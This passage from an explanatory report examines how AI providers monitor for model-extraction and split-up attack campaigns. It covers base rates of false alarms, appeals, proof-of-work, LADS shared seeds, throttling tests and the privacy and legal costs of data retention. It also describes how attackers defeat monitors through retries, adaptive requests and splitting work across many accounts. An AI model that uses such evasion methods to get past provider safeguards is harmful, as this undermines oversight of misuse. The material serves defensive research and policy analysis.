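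Retries also defeated policies that had worked well in a more favorable version of the test. The text classifier had held attack success to 8.75%, and the matching ledger had held it to zero. After one retry, both figures rose to about 99%. In a separate simulation, an attacker's program that learned only from whether requests passed or failed reached 99.4% success, compared with 47.2% for one that didn't adapt. The provider can't learn from a block in the same way, because it never finds out whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

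### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two studies count false alarms over different populations. Brown and colleagues count refusals among all innocent conversations, most of which have little to do with the attack. Sun and colleagues concentrate on people who want the same thing as the attacker. If a share π of benign requests are matched, then

total share blocked = π × (share of matched requests blocked) + (1 − π) × (share of unrelated requests blocked)

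In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, π was 0.061%. At that level, an exact ledger that blocks 25.5% of matched requests and no unrelated ones blocks about 155 requests in every million. That is a low overall false-alarm rate, but all 155 would come from people with a legitimate need for a particular capability, perhaps security engineers, who would lose a quarter of what they asked for. A provider needs both the overall rate and the rate for matched requests to judge whether a monitor is acceptable.

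A monitor's performance also depends on how many matched benign requests there are for each attack request. On the new tasks, when there was one, the running-summary policy stayed within both caps and held attack success to 40% on the first attempt. When there were more than 11, every policy within the caps let at least 99.4% of attacks succeed.

The studies also differ in what the pieces of an attack have in common. Brown and colleagues' monitor works because sessions that serve one objective tend to share details that show up in their embeddings. For example, several sessions in an attack on one company's systems may mention the same software. Sun and colleagues removed such shared details by choosing at random which interchangeable requests came from the attacker. Their assumption that requests are interchangeable fits a task built from generic parts better than an attack on a particular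 target.

Repeated attempts can help the defender if they leave useful evidence, and the attacker if they don't. In Brown and colleagues' two-month exercise, related attempts made later ones easier to flag. TwinGate also did better against a live attacker than expected from its main test, because the attacker's failed requests gave it more to compare. In Sun and colleagues' model, a retry looks like a request from another ordinary user, and new identities are free. If each block put an account at risk, or each new identity required a payment or document, an attacker couldn't keep trying so easily.

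Neither study measured how often real customers ask for the pieces of a harmful task. Sun and colleagues built their benign requests from the attacker's requests and dropped tasks with fewer than ten matches for any piece, so every task in their dataset has plenty of matches. They also chose how to group the ordinary users. Brown and colleagues took their innocent traffic from public collections, which may contain few people doing legitimate security work. A provider could search its own logs for requests that match known pieces and check how many come from established customers. That would give it realistic values for D and for how much blocking unfamiliar groups would harm legitimate customers, although some of the requests it counted as benign might come from attackers it hadn't found.

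## Acting on an alarm, and what false alarms and computation cost

Most of the accounts that a monitor flags may be innocent, even if the monitor seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them belong to extraction campaigns. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, both counted per account, flags 900 campaign accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. Only about 8% of its flags are right. If b is the share of accounts that belong to campaigns, the general formula is

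share of flags that are right = (b × detection rate) / (b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

A provider that automatically banned every flagged account would ban 11 innocent users for each campaign account. Catching every campaign account would improve this only slightly, and 9% of flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 0.1%, the rate Anthropic says its own safeguards stay below, 47% of flags would be correct, assuming Anthropic measures that rate per account. To reach 90%, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

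The share of flags that are right also depends on how common campaigns are. If 25,000 of the million accounts belonged to campaigns, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, 70% of the original monitor's flags would be right. A provider doesn't know in advance how many accounts belong to campaigns, so it has to investigate a sample of flags before it can judge how far to trust the rest.

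Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a weekly monitor flagged a random 1% of innocent accounts each time, each would have a 41% chance of being flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall on the same unusual customers again and again instead of at random.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

People who evaluate models are likely to be among those customers. School mathematics tests often triggered Khilar's monitor, but MMLU, which covers many subjects, triggered it in only 2% to 7% of weeks. An evaluator's risk therefore depends on how narrow the test is. The accounts whose queries looked most like a training dataset were innocent in every week of the study, so a provider can't treat that resemblance as proof.

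Monitors that look for decomposed cyberattacks may wrongly block security researchers. Brown and colleagues use a language model to make their monitor's final decisions, and they tell it that its policy is deliberately conservative and may block legitimate defensive work.

Heavy users also encounter more false alarms because a monitor checks more of their conversations. At the 4.30% rate of wrongful refusals from Brown and colleagues' heavy-traffic test, a developer who opened 20 conversations a day would have a 58% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each day, if every conversation carried the same independent risk. A company with 1,000 conversations a day could expect 43 of them to be interrupted.

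### Review and appeal

Human review before a ban can prevent many of these mistakes, but it takes time. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the 10,890 flags in the first example would take 1,815 hours, or about 45 weeks of full-time work for one person. The reviewer also needs evidence the monitor didn't use, such as payment records or the customer's explanation, because someone who only rereads the same prompts may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

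Appeals correct some mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned Claude user can log in and submit a form, and the safeguards team can then investigate. Consumers banned for breaking Anthropic's usage policy can still export their data.

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 reversals for every 100 appeals. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. These figures cover every kind of policy violation, so they don't show how often the company mistakes honest customers for copiers.

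Mistaken bans can be common even when the reversal rate is low, because many innocent people may never appeal. In 2024, the number of appeals was about 3% of the number of bans. If 3% of the 9,990 innocent users in the first example appealed and all of them won, about 9,700 would still be banned.

### Slowing and checking accounts

A provider can respond to a weak alarm with something less drastic than a ban. Zhao and colleagues note that protecting a model without reducing its performance is particularly hard in high-stakes applications. For example, a hospital may not be able to wait for an appeal if its software stops receiving answers.

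A rate limit slows an account without closing it. On the busiest day of the alleged Alibaba campaign, a limit of 200 requests per account would have forced the operators to use about 15,000 accounts instead of roughly 3,500. An ordinary user who sends 125 requests a day wouldn't reach this limit, but a business whose software sends thousands would. The limit would not affect accounts like those in the alleged Moonshot relay, which averaged six requests a day.

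Asking flagged users to verify their identity lets innocent ones clear themselves. Suppose the provider asks all 10,890 flagged users for proof of identity, and 95% of the innocent users pass but only 10% of the campaign accounts do. The provider would remove 810 campaign accounts and about 500 innocent ones, whereas automatic bans would remove 900 and 9,990. The pass rates are assumptions, and an operator with a good supply of identities would do better than 10%. Honest users would also have to spend time and share personal documents because of an alarm that was probably wrong.

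A ban harms innocent users the most. A banned operator loses some time and has to pay for a replacement identity, and the operators Anthropic banned in 2026 often returned quickly.

### Charging more as extraction grows

Providers could instead make each request more burdensome as a user's estimated extraction grows. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested a version that requires more computing time. Before releasing an answer, the server sends the user's computer a puzzle. The computer must find an ending for a given string that makes a hash function, which scrambles text into a fixed-length number, produce a result starting with k binary zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with one calculation. Twenty zeros require about a million attempts, and each additional zero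 doubles the work.

To set the difficulty, the researchers trained 50 or 250 extra models on the service's training data and had them vote on each request. A request adds more to the user's total when the models disagree, because the answer then reveals more about the training data. The server compares this total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of requests. If the difference is x, the target time for the puzzle is

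time = aˣ

With a set at 1.0075, as in the experiments, the time doubles for about every 93 units of difference.

The table shows the results for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. The last column gives the accuracy of a new model trained on the answers.

| User | Requests | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
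| Copier using unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Copier using synthetic pictures | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Copier with suitable pictures | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The puzzles added between 3% and 23% to an honest user's time across the three models in the main comparison. They made copying with unrelated photographs hundreds of times slower on the digit model. But a copier who already had suitable pictures faced about the same delay as an honest user and made the most accurate copy. The puzzles take longer when requests look unusual, whether or not those requests are useful to a copier.

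Even a long delay may cost little money. If an hour on one processor costs five cents, 5.9 hours of puzzles cost about 30 cents. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware solves the puzzles sooner and that an attacker can divide them among several machines. For copiers who use many accounts, they suggest pricing each request separately, so that dividing requests among accounts brings no discount, but they left testing this to future work. Training dozens of extra models would be impractical for a provider whose main product is a frontier language model.

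### Making answers harder to combine

Another option is to make the answers a user receives less useful for copying the model as their queries accumulate. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) does this for encoders, models that convert an input into a list of numbers. It adds more noise as a user's requests cover more of the range of possible outputs. An ordinary user with a narrow task receives little noise, but an honest search company that indexes documents on every subject could receive much more.

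The defense also transforms each account's numbers differently, for example by shuffling their order. A single user's numbers stay consistent, but a copier has to convert the numbers from different accounts into a common form before combining them. That takes extra requests and computation, and the resulting copy is still worse. A language model provider can't shuffle the words in its answers without making them unreadable, so it needs another way to make extra accounts less useful.

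Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, found one in the randomness that language models already use. A model normally chooses each token by chance, according to probabilities it has calculated. Software generates these random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same prompt with the same seed produces the same answer. Services normally use a fresh seed for every request. The researchers' method, called LADS, calculates it instead:

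seed = SG(i, a)

Here i is the topic group, or bucket, that contains the request, and a is the number of requests the account has made in that bucket so far. SG is a secret function that gives every pair of numbers a different seed.

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask their first question about fractions. Both requests use the seed for (fractions, 1), so if the questions are identical, the answers are too. Ana's second question uses the seed for (fractions, 2). Since her seeds never repeat, her answers are as varied as they would be without the defense. But a copier who asks the same question from 50 new accounts gets the same answer 50 times instead of 50 different ones.

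The lack of variety should make a student model worse at questions it hasn't seen. With K accounts sending T requests each, the gap between a student's performance on its training examples and on new ones normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of LADS, which has no prompts or buckets, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For 50 accounts, this makes the theoretical limit on the gap about seven times larger (√50). In the full version, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), where N is the number of buckets in the copier's task. The method therefore works best when a task has far fewer buckets than the copier has accounts, and less well against someone copying many subjects.

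Diao and colleagues tested this by training three student models on answers from Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model. They worded each prompt ten ways. To imitate imperfect grouping, they gave prompts in the same bucket a shared seed 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
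| School mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Harder mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Harder mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the students' gains. That would make a campaign less productive, but every student still improved substantially. The researchers turned off the teacher's thinking mode, so the tests didn't measure how well LADS protects the long reasoning that some copiers want.

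A test with image generators suggests that accurate grouping is essential. Fifty simulated accounts collected a million pictures, and the researchers scored the student's pictures by their statistical distance from real photographs, so lower is better. The score worsened from 8.5 without LADS to 29.8 with full sharing and correct buckets. When the researchers set sharing to 70% strength and deliberately put 70% of requests in the right bucket, the score was 9.2, only slightly worse than with no defense.

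LADS avoids the base-rate problem because the provider can apply it to everyone without deciding who is a copier. But it worsens the service for honest people who use several accounts. A research group that spread an evaluation over many accounts would receive less varied answers and could draw the wrong conclusions about the model. Diao and colleagues recommend giving such groups approved access without the shared seeds. They acknowledge that a copier might adapt to the defense, and they offer no formal guarantee against this.

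### Slowing a group to see whether its work moves

A provider can also use a response to gather evidence. Khilar proposes slowing a flagged group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Campaigns whose software switches routes after a block might react this way. The test has four steps:

1. The provider chooses a flagged group and a separate set of accounts to watch. Khilar watched the 50 accounts whose queries were skewed most strongly in the same direction as the group's.
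2. Each week for 12 weeks, the provider flips a coin to decide whether to slow the flagged group. It starts again if the flips would slow the group every week or never.
3. The provider compares how much the watched accounts ask about the suspect topic in slowed weeks and in normal weeks. It also checks for a response one week later.
4. It repeats the calculation for every schedule the coin could have produced, of which there are 2¹² − 2, or 4,094. If at most 1% of them give a difference as large as the real one, the provider concludes that work moved between the accounts.

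The main advantage is that the provider doesn't have to assume that past weeks were typical. A homework deadline may change what people ask, but it is unrelated to the provider's coin flips. With a 1% limit, the test takes at least seven weeks. Six weeks allow only 62 schedules, so even the most extreme result would have a probability of 1.6%.

Khilar tested the method only in simulations built from real chat logs. With no campaign present, the method gave one false alarm in 120 runs. When the flagged group contained about half of a campaign's accounts, the method detected every campaign that moved its work to its other accounts. Campaigns that didn't move their work avoided detection but lost 40% of their throughput. In the largest population (10,000 accounts), the flagged group already contained the whole campaign, which therefore had no unflagged accounts to move its work to.

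Innocent teams reacted in the same way. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts with automatic failover, which sends work to another account when one slows down. With half of the team's accounts in the flagged group, the test gave a positive result in 82% to 98% of runs. A positive result therefore shows that accounts share work, but not that they are copying a model. Its usefulness depends on how many honest customers use failover, which only providers can measure.

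The test also harms people unconnected to the campaign. Khilar estimates that the provider would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. The campaign could still collect answers for 12 weeks, although the slowdown could reduce how many it got.

Khilar also simulated a test that slows nobody down. The provider adds one of four equivalent follow-up suggestions, chosen at random, to each answer, then checks whether other accounts act on it. When a campaign acted on 10% of the suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks in 62% of cases. The test was exactly as likely to detect an innocent team that shared answers.

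### Computing time and storage

Brown and colleagues' monitor has to decide before a user receives an answer, so its calculations can add to the wait. Ignoring constant factors, the cost of checking one request is

cost = C₁ + (d × M + M log M) + q × C₂

C₁ is the computation the language model uses to score each request. The middle terms cover comparing an embedding of d numbers with M cluster centers and sorting the results. C₂ is the computation a second language model uses to read the collected evidence, and q is 1 if the request needs this second step and 0 otherwise.

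If each embedding has 1,000 numbers and there are 10,000 clusters, comparing a request with every cluster's center takes about 10 million multiplications. Comparing it with a million stored sessions would take a billion, and regrouping all those sessions for each new request would take about 10¹⁵. Clustering requests as they arrive therefore makes a live monitor feasible. Running the first language model may still be expensive, but a provider that already checks every session with a language model would pay for that anyway.

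The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. The rest include those that wait for the second language model. Brown and colleagues found that the delay among the slowest 1% varied from run to run, partly because some runs sent more suspicious requests for review. If 1% of requests each waited an extra five seconds, the average would rise by only 0.05 seconds, but those users would notice the delay.

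A delay in 1% of requests can also affect far more than 1% of tasks. An agent may send 200 requests to complete one piece of software. If delays were random, the agent would have an 87% chance of at least one delay. Delays would probably be more common in work that resembles an attack, so honest security engineers would wait more often than other customers.

The data stored by Brown and colleagues' monitor grew in proportion to the number of clusters. The centers of 10,000 clusters would take up about 40 megabytes at four bytes per number. If each cluster also kept 20 suspicious sessions of 20 kilobytes, the text would add 4 gigabytes. During the two-month exercise, keeping ambiguous sessions in the clusters too long also caused many false alarms.

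Other defenses need less storage. The proof-of-work system keeps one number per user, while LADS keeps a counter for each bucket an account has used. LADS also has to find the right bucket for every request, but existing search software can do this in milliseconds.

A monitor that runs once a week doesn't delay anyone's answers. The search in Khilar's monitor took about 0.2 seconds per weekly window on one graphics processor, and the amount of computation in its main step doesn't depend on the number of accounts. Khilar estimates that the multi-group search would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week on a service with 100,000. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 27 hours a week to clear them.

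## What the monitoring costs users in privacy, and designs that reduce it

A provider can't know in advance whose requests will add up to something harmful, so a cumulative monitor has to keep records on every user, and almost all of these records concern people who have done nothing wrong.

### The records and what they expose

| Record | Why a monitor needs it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
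| Prompts and answers | To judge what several requests add up to | Illnesses, legal troubles, trade secrets, passwords and other people's details |
| Embeddings | To find related requests quickly | The subject of a prompt and often its wording |
| Suspicion scores | To carry evidence forward after the text is gone | An accusation that may be wrong |
| Timestamps and request counts | To spot bursts and shared software | Working hours, sleep and a company's busy periods |
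| IP addresses and device details | To link sessions and accounts | Approximate location, employer and household |
| Payment details | To link accounts | Legal name, bank and who pays for whom |
| Identity documents and selfies | To limit each person to one account | Material for identity theft, including a face that nobody can replace |

Linking accounts makes these records more sensitive. A question about an abortion or a tax debt is hard to trace if it comes from an account with a throwaway email address. Once the provider links that account to a passport, anyone who obtains the records can see who asked the question.

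Such records have already leaked. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats. That October, the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached one of its suppliers and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

Courts can override a company's promise to delete user data. In 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for months. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve.

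A provider may also find new uses for the user data it holds. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic notes that scientists using Claude sometimes disclose secrets that could help others defend against biological threats. It suggests this information could inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Many people would welcome a search of user data to find a weapons program, but a government could ask for the same kind of search to find dissidents or journalists.

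A monitor can use a long history without keeping the original text for long. Khilar's monitor sets its threshold from at least eight past weeks, each compared with the four weeks before it, so it uses about twelve weeks of history. That is nearly three times the 30 days that providers commonly keep prompts. But the monitor uses only averages, measures of variation and one score per week from the older weeks. A provider could calculate these before deleting the prompts and embeddings, and the monitor would still work.

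### Why embeddings are not anonymous

Software can often turn an embedding back into text, even though the embedding is only a list of numbers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct word for word, but a thief may not need to reconstruct them. To find which customers asked about depression, a thief can embed a question about depression and look for stored embeddings close to it.

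Combining an account's queries hides some of this detail. Khilar's topic fingerprints blend all of an account's queries for the week, so a fingerprint of 33 varied queries reveals little about any one of them, though a fingerprint of a single query may reveal nearly as much as that query's embedding. Deleting the account name doesn't reliably make a prompt anonymous, because the prompt may contain its author's name, employer or address.

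### What a refusal can reveal about other users

A monitor that pools everyone's queries can leak information even if nobody breaks into it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2024) showed that filters that compare a new query with other users' earlier ones can reveal those earlier queries. The monitor's decision depends on what other users asked, so anyone who sees the decision learns something about their queries.

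If a monitor refuses a question about a flaw in one company's software only after other people have asked related questions, the refusal reveals that others are investigating the same flaw. The salary auditor whose refusals revealed a manager's bonus had the same weakness. A monitor that totals each account's history separately avoids this problem, since its decisions depend only on that user's requests. But if a provider wrongly links strangers' accounts, each of them can learn something about the others.

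The provider could add noise to the pooled monitor's decisions, as the custodian of a database does under differential privacy. If any one account can change the probability of an alarm by at most a factor of e^ε, then k accounts together can change it by at most e^(kε). This also limits how well the monitor can detect a campaign that uses k accounts:

detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × false-alarm rate

With ε at 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor could detect at most 1.5% of refused tasks split among four accounts. For a copying campaign with fifty accounts, e^(kε) is 148, so the formula sets no limit. Strong privacy for individuals is therefore compatible with looking for large copying campaigns across all users, but not with looking for a task split among four accounts.

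### The conflict over zero data retention

Some customers can't let an outside company hold their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the risk of a later leak or subpoena, but also removes the history that a stateful monitor needs.

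On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

The September report added evidence from biology. The platform that served virologists in unsupported countries used a ZDR service to hide the content of their requests. Much of what Anthropic reports about the operation comes from conversations the platform's developers had with Claude outside the ZDR channel, in which they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. If Anthropic had been unable to read those conversations, it would have known much less about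 the platform's purpose.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. It concludes from cases like these that safe access to advanced biology requires at least basic data retention as well as checks on customers. The search required stored data, and it meant examining many scientists' work because of where they worked, even though they were doing nothing unusual.

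The table shows the two companies' terms for business customers in late 2026.

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers | Main exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard API | Deleted within 30 days | Longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law |
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Not stored after the answer | Up to two years if flagged; Covered Models need special authorization |
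| Anthropic, Covered Models | Stored for 30 days | Approved staff can read flagged content |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Can stay in the customer's own cloud storage | Software checks a rolling window; the customer reviews flags |
| OpenAI, standard API | Kept in abuse logs for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Left out of abuse logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse |
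| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Stay in storage the customer controls | OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's systems | No human review unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content only | Staff may read it; OpenAI must notify the customer first |

The Anthropic terms come from the company's *API and data retention*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and its page on Covered Models. The OpenAI terms come from its developer documentation and its August announcement of Private Safety Processing. OpenAI uses the last two arrangements when it withdraws ZDR for particular models and customers. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks.

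These limits mostly concern the text of conversations. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information separately, as system data. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It could use these to count how often an account looked suspicious, but five moderately suspicious scores wouldn't show whether the five requests were parts of one task.

Most flags may be wrong. If so, most of the conversations that Anthropic could keep for two years under the exception for flagged content belong to innocent users. Two years is 24 times as long as it keeps conversations with a Covered Model.

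Consumers have fewer options. ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic's consumer terms in October 2025 allowed the company to keep a chat for up to five years if the user had agreed to its use in training.

### Monitoring conversations the provider's staff can't read

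OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give business customers the benefits of ZDR without losing the history. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, or into OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
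2. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer who disagrees can choose to share the conversations as evidence.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards uses the same basic idea, but sends its flags to the customer to investigate. More than 100 companies helped develop it. Eight members of an organization for large financial institutions worked on questions such as who holds the keys and when a person may look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage. Until the system was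 ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the models it had said required retention.

Both systems allow a running total for each customer. They work well for a bank that wants to catch a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the bank would want to investigate, but less well when the customer itself is dishonest. An alert sent to the operator of the biology platform, for example, would mainly warn the operator. OpenAI's signal gives the provider a chance to intervene, but its staff would have to judge a customer without seeing the evidence.

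Tasks split between customers are another problem. If two companies each hold half of a task in their own storage, an alert category from each wouldn't show that the halves fit together. Customers also still have to trust the provider's software, which must read their conversations in some form to analyze them.

### People whose requests were relayed without their knowledge

Investigations can expose people who never chose to use the monitored service. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, and that Xiaomi replayed saved conversations through it. When Anthropic investigated, it found names, email addresses, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. One engineer had entered working passwords or keys from several major Chinese companies. Another user, who Anthropic thinks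 is probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a person who hadn't used any AI service.

A similar problem arose with a network of fake dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with personas that ran on Claude, while the apps claimed that everyone on them was human. In some of the conversations Anthropic sampled, people disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

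The relay operators and the dating studio were responsible for sending this information to Anthropic, but monitoring increased the exposure because people at Anthropic read some of it. Ignoring the conversations would not have helped the victims, because the relays would have continued. A provider could reduce the harm by having software mask names, contact details and passwords before an investigator opens a transcript. It could also warn the owners of exposed passwords, but it would have to use their personal data to find them. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers what had happened.

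### What European privacy law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, data in which a code replaces the person's name is still covered if someone could reasonably use other information to identify the person. An embedding that a provider stores next to an account number is therefore personal data for that provider.

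Three principles in Article 5 apply to cumulative monitoring. Purpose limitation means that a provider must state why it collects data and can't later use them for something incompatible. If it collected a phone number to prevent duplicate accounts, it couldn't simply use the number for advertising. Data minimization limits collection to what the purpose requires. A provider that could find a network of linked accounts from request times alone would struggle to justify reading the prompts as well. Storage limitation requires deletion once the data are no longer necessary. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so a provider has to justify its retention period, whether 30 days or two years, with evidence about how long extraction campaigns last.

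The provider also needs a legal ground under Article 6, and some of the obvious ones fit badly:

- Consent doesn't work well, because people can withdraw it at any time and attackers would.
- The contract ground applies only to someone who is a party to the contract. It doesn't cover a patient whose details a hospital employee types into a prompt.
- A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or national law, so a reporting duty under American law isn't enough.
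- Legitimate interests is the most promising ground. The provider must show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' interests don't outweigh it. Recitals 47 and 49 recognize fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexuality, all of which people discuss with chatbots. It also protects biometric data used to identify someone, such as a selfie that software matches to a passport. To process any of this data, a provider needs more than legitimate interests. It also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet for a monitor that keeps everyone's conversations.

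Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes alone. A single refused prompt is unlikely to qualify, but a ban might if a developer's business depends on the account. A provider can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the provider relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Adding a reviewer who approves every flag wouldn't avoid the rule. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

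Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for its business API, meaning it handles data on the customer's instructions. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data becomes a controller, with a controller's duties. A provider that monitors conversations to protect its own model from copying could therefore become a controller.

The law gives bystanders limited protection. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else, normally within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider that has only fragments of relayed conversations could probably rely on this exception, and the people concerned would then not be told that it holds their data.

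### Anonymity and people without documents

Identity checks deter some people from seeking advice, for example about leaving a violent partner, reporting an employer's crime or being gay in a country that punishes it. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, argued in 2015 that anonymity deserves strong protection because it lets people form opinions without interference. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). That ruling restricts governments, not companies, so a provider can demand a passport, but a law requiring providers to do so could face a constitutional challenge.

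From 2007, South Korea similarly required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the Nate and Cyworld sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

Document checks also exclude people who have no documents. The World Bank estimates that over 800 million people have none, mostly in poorer countries. Others, such as refugees or people whose documents no longer match their name or appearance, have papers that a provider won't accept.

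A provider can limit identity checks to users who want the most dangerous capabilities, or to accounts that look suspicious. Limiting checks by capability works well for advanced biology, where there are few legitimate users and most belong to an institution that can vouch for them. It works less well against model copying, because copiers want the same general-purpose models as everyone else. Checking only suspicious accounts still means checking many of the innocent users whom monitors flag by mistake.

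Sun and colleagues accept that strong identity checks tie accounts more closely to the people behind them only "at a cost in access and privacy". Several designs are meant to reduce these losses.

### Studying groups of conversations instead of people

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system that lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model write a description of each remaining group. Another check removes descriptions that could identify someone. On artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic says Clio also helped find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation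 broke the rules.

The ordinary version of Clio doesn't provide a running total for each person, because analysts see only groups of conversations. Safety staff can use a version that links results back to accounts, which restores the total but gives up much of the privacy. Borrowed or purchased accounts don't necessarily hide a large campaign, since Clio groups conversations by content. But a task split into six requests could go unreported because its group is too small.

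### Deleting most of the history early

A provider can also keep full records briefly, then retain only the suspicious parts. Brown and colleagues' 2025 monitor, which stores each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, could work this way. If a user had sent 400 prompts, the provider could delete 370 of them and still have the evidence the monitor needs. A reviewer would see the remaining 30 only if the second model flagged the user.

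This design preserves a running total for each account, but the 30 prompts it keeps may be the most embarrassing ones, since a guard model could rank a question about poison or suicide above one about cooking. If the provider instead deletes everything after 30 days, it protects those prompts too, but the log will never contain all of a task spread over two months.

Early deletion does not stop attackers from using lent or sold accounts. Each account has its own history, so an attacker who switches to one starts with an empty record or adds to someone else's.

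### Anonymous tokens

Anonymous tokens let a provider limit how much each person uses without learning which requests are theirs. A user proves their identity once and receives, for example, 1,000 tokens for the month. Each request uses up one token. The provider can tell that a token is genuine and unused, but not who received it.

One way to do this is with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982. The provider has a public number N, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The user picks a token m, disguises it with a random number r, and sends

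m × rᵉ

All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by N. The provider signs the blinded token by raising it to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The user divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen.

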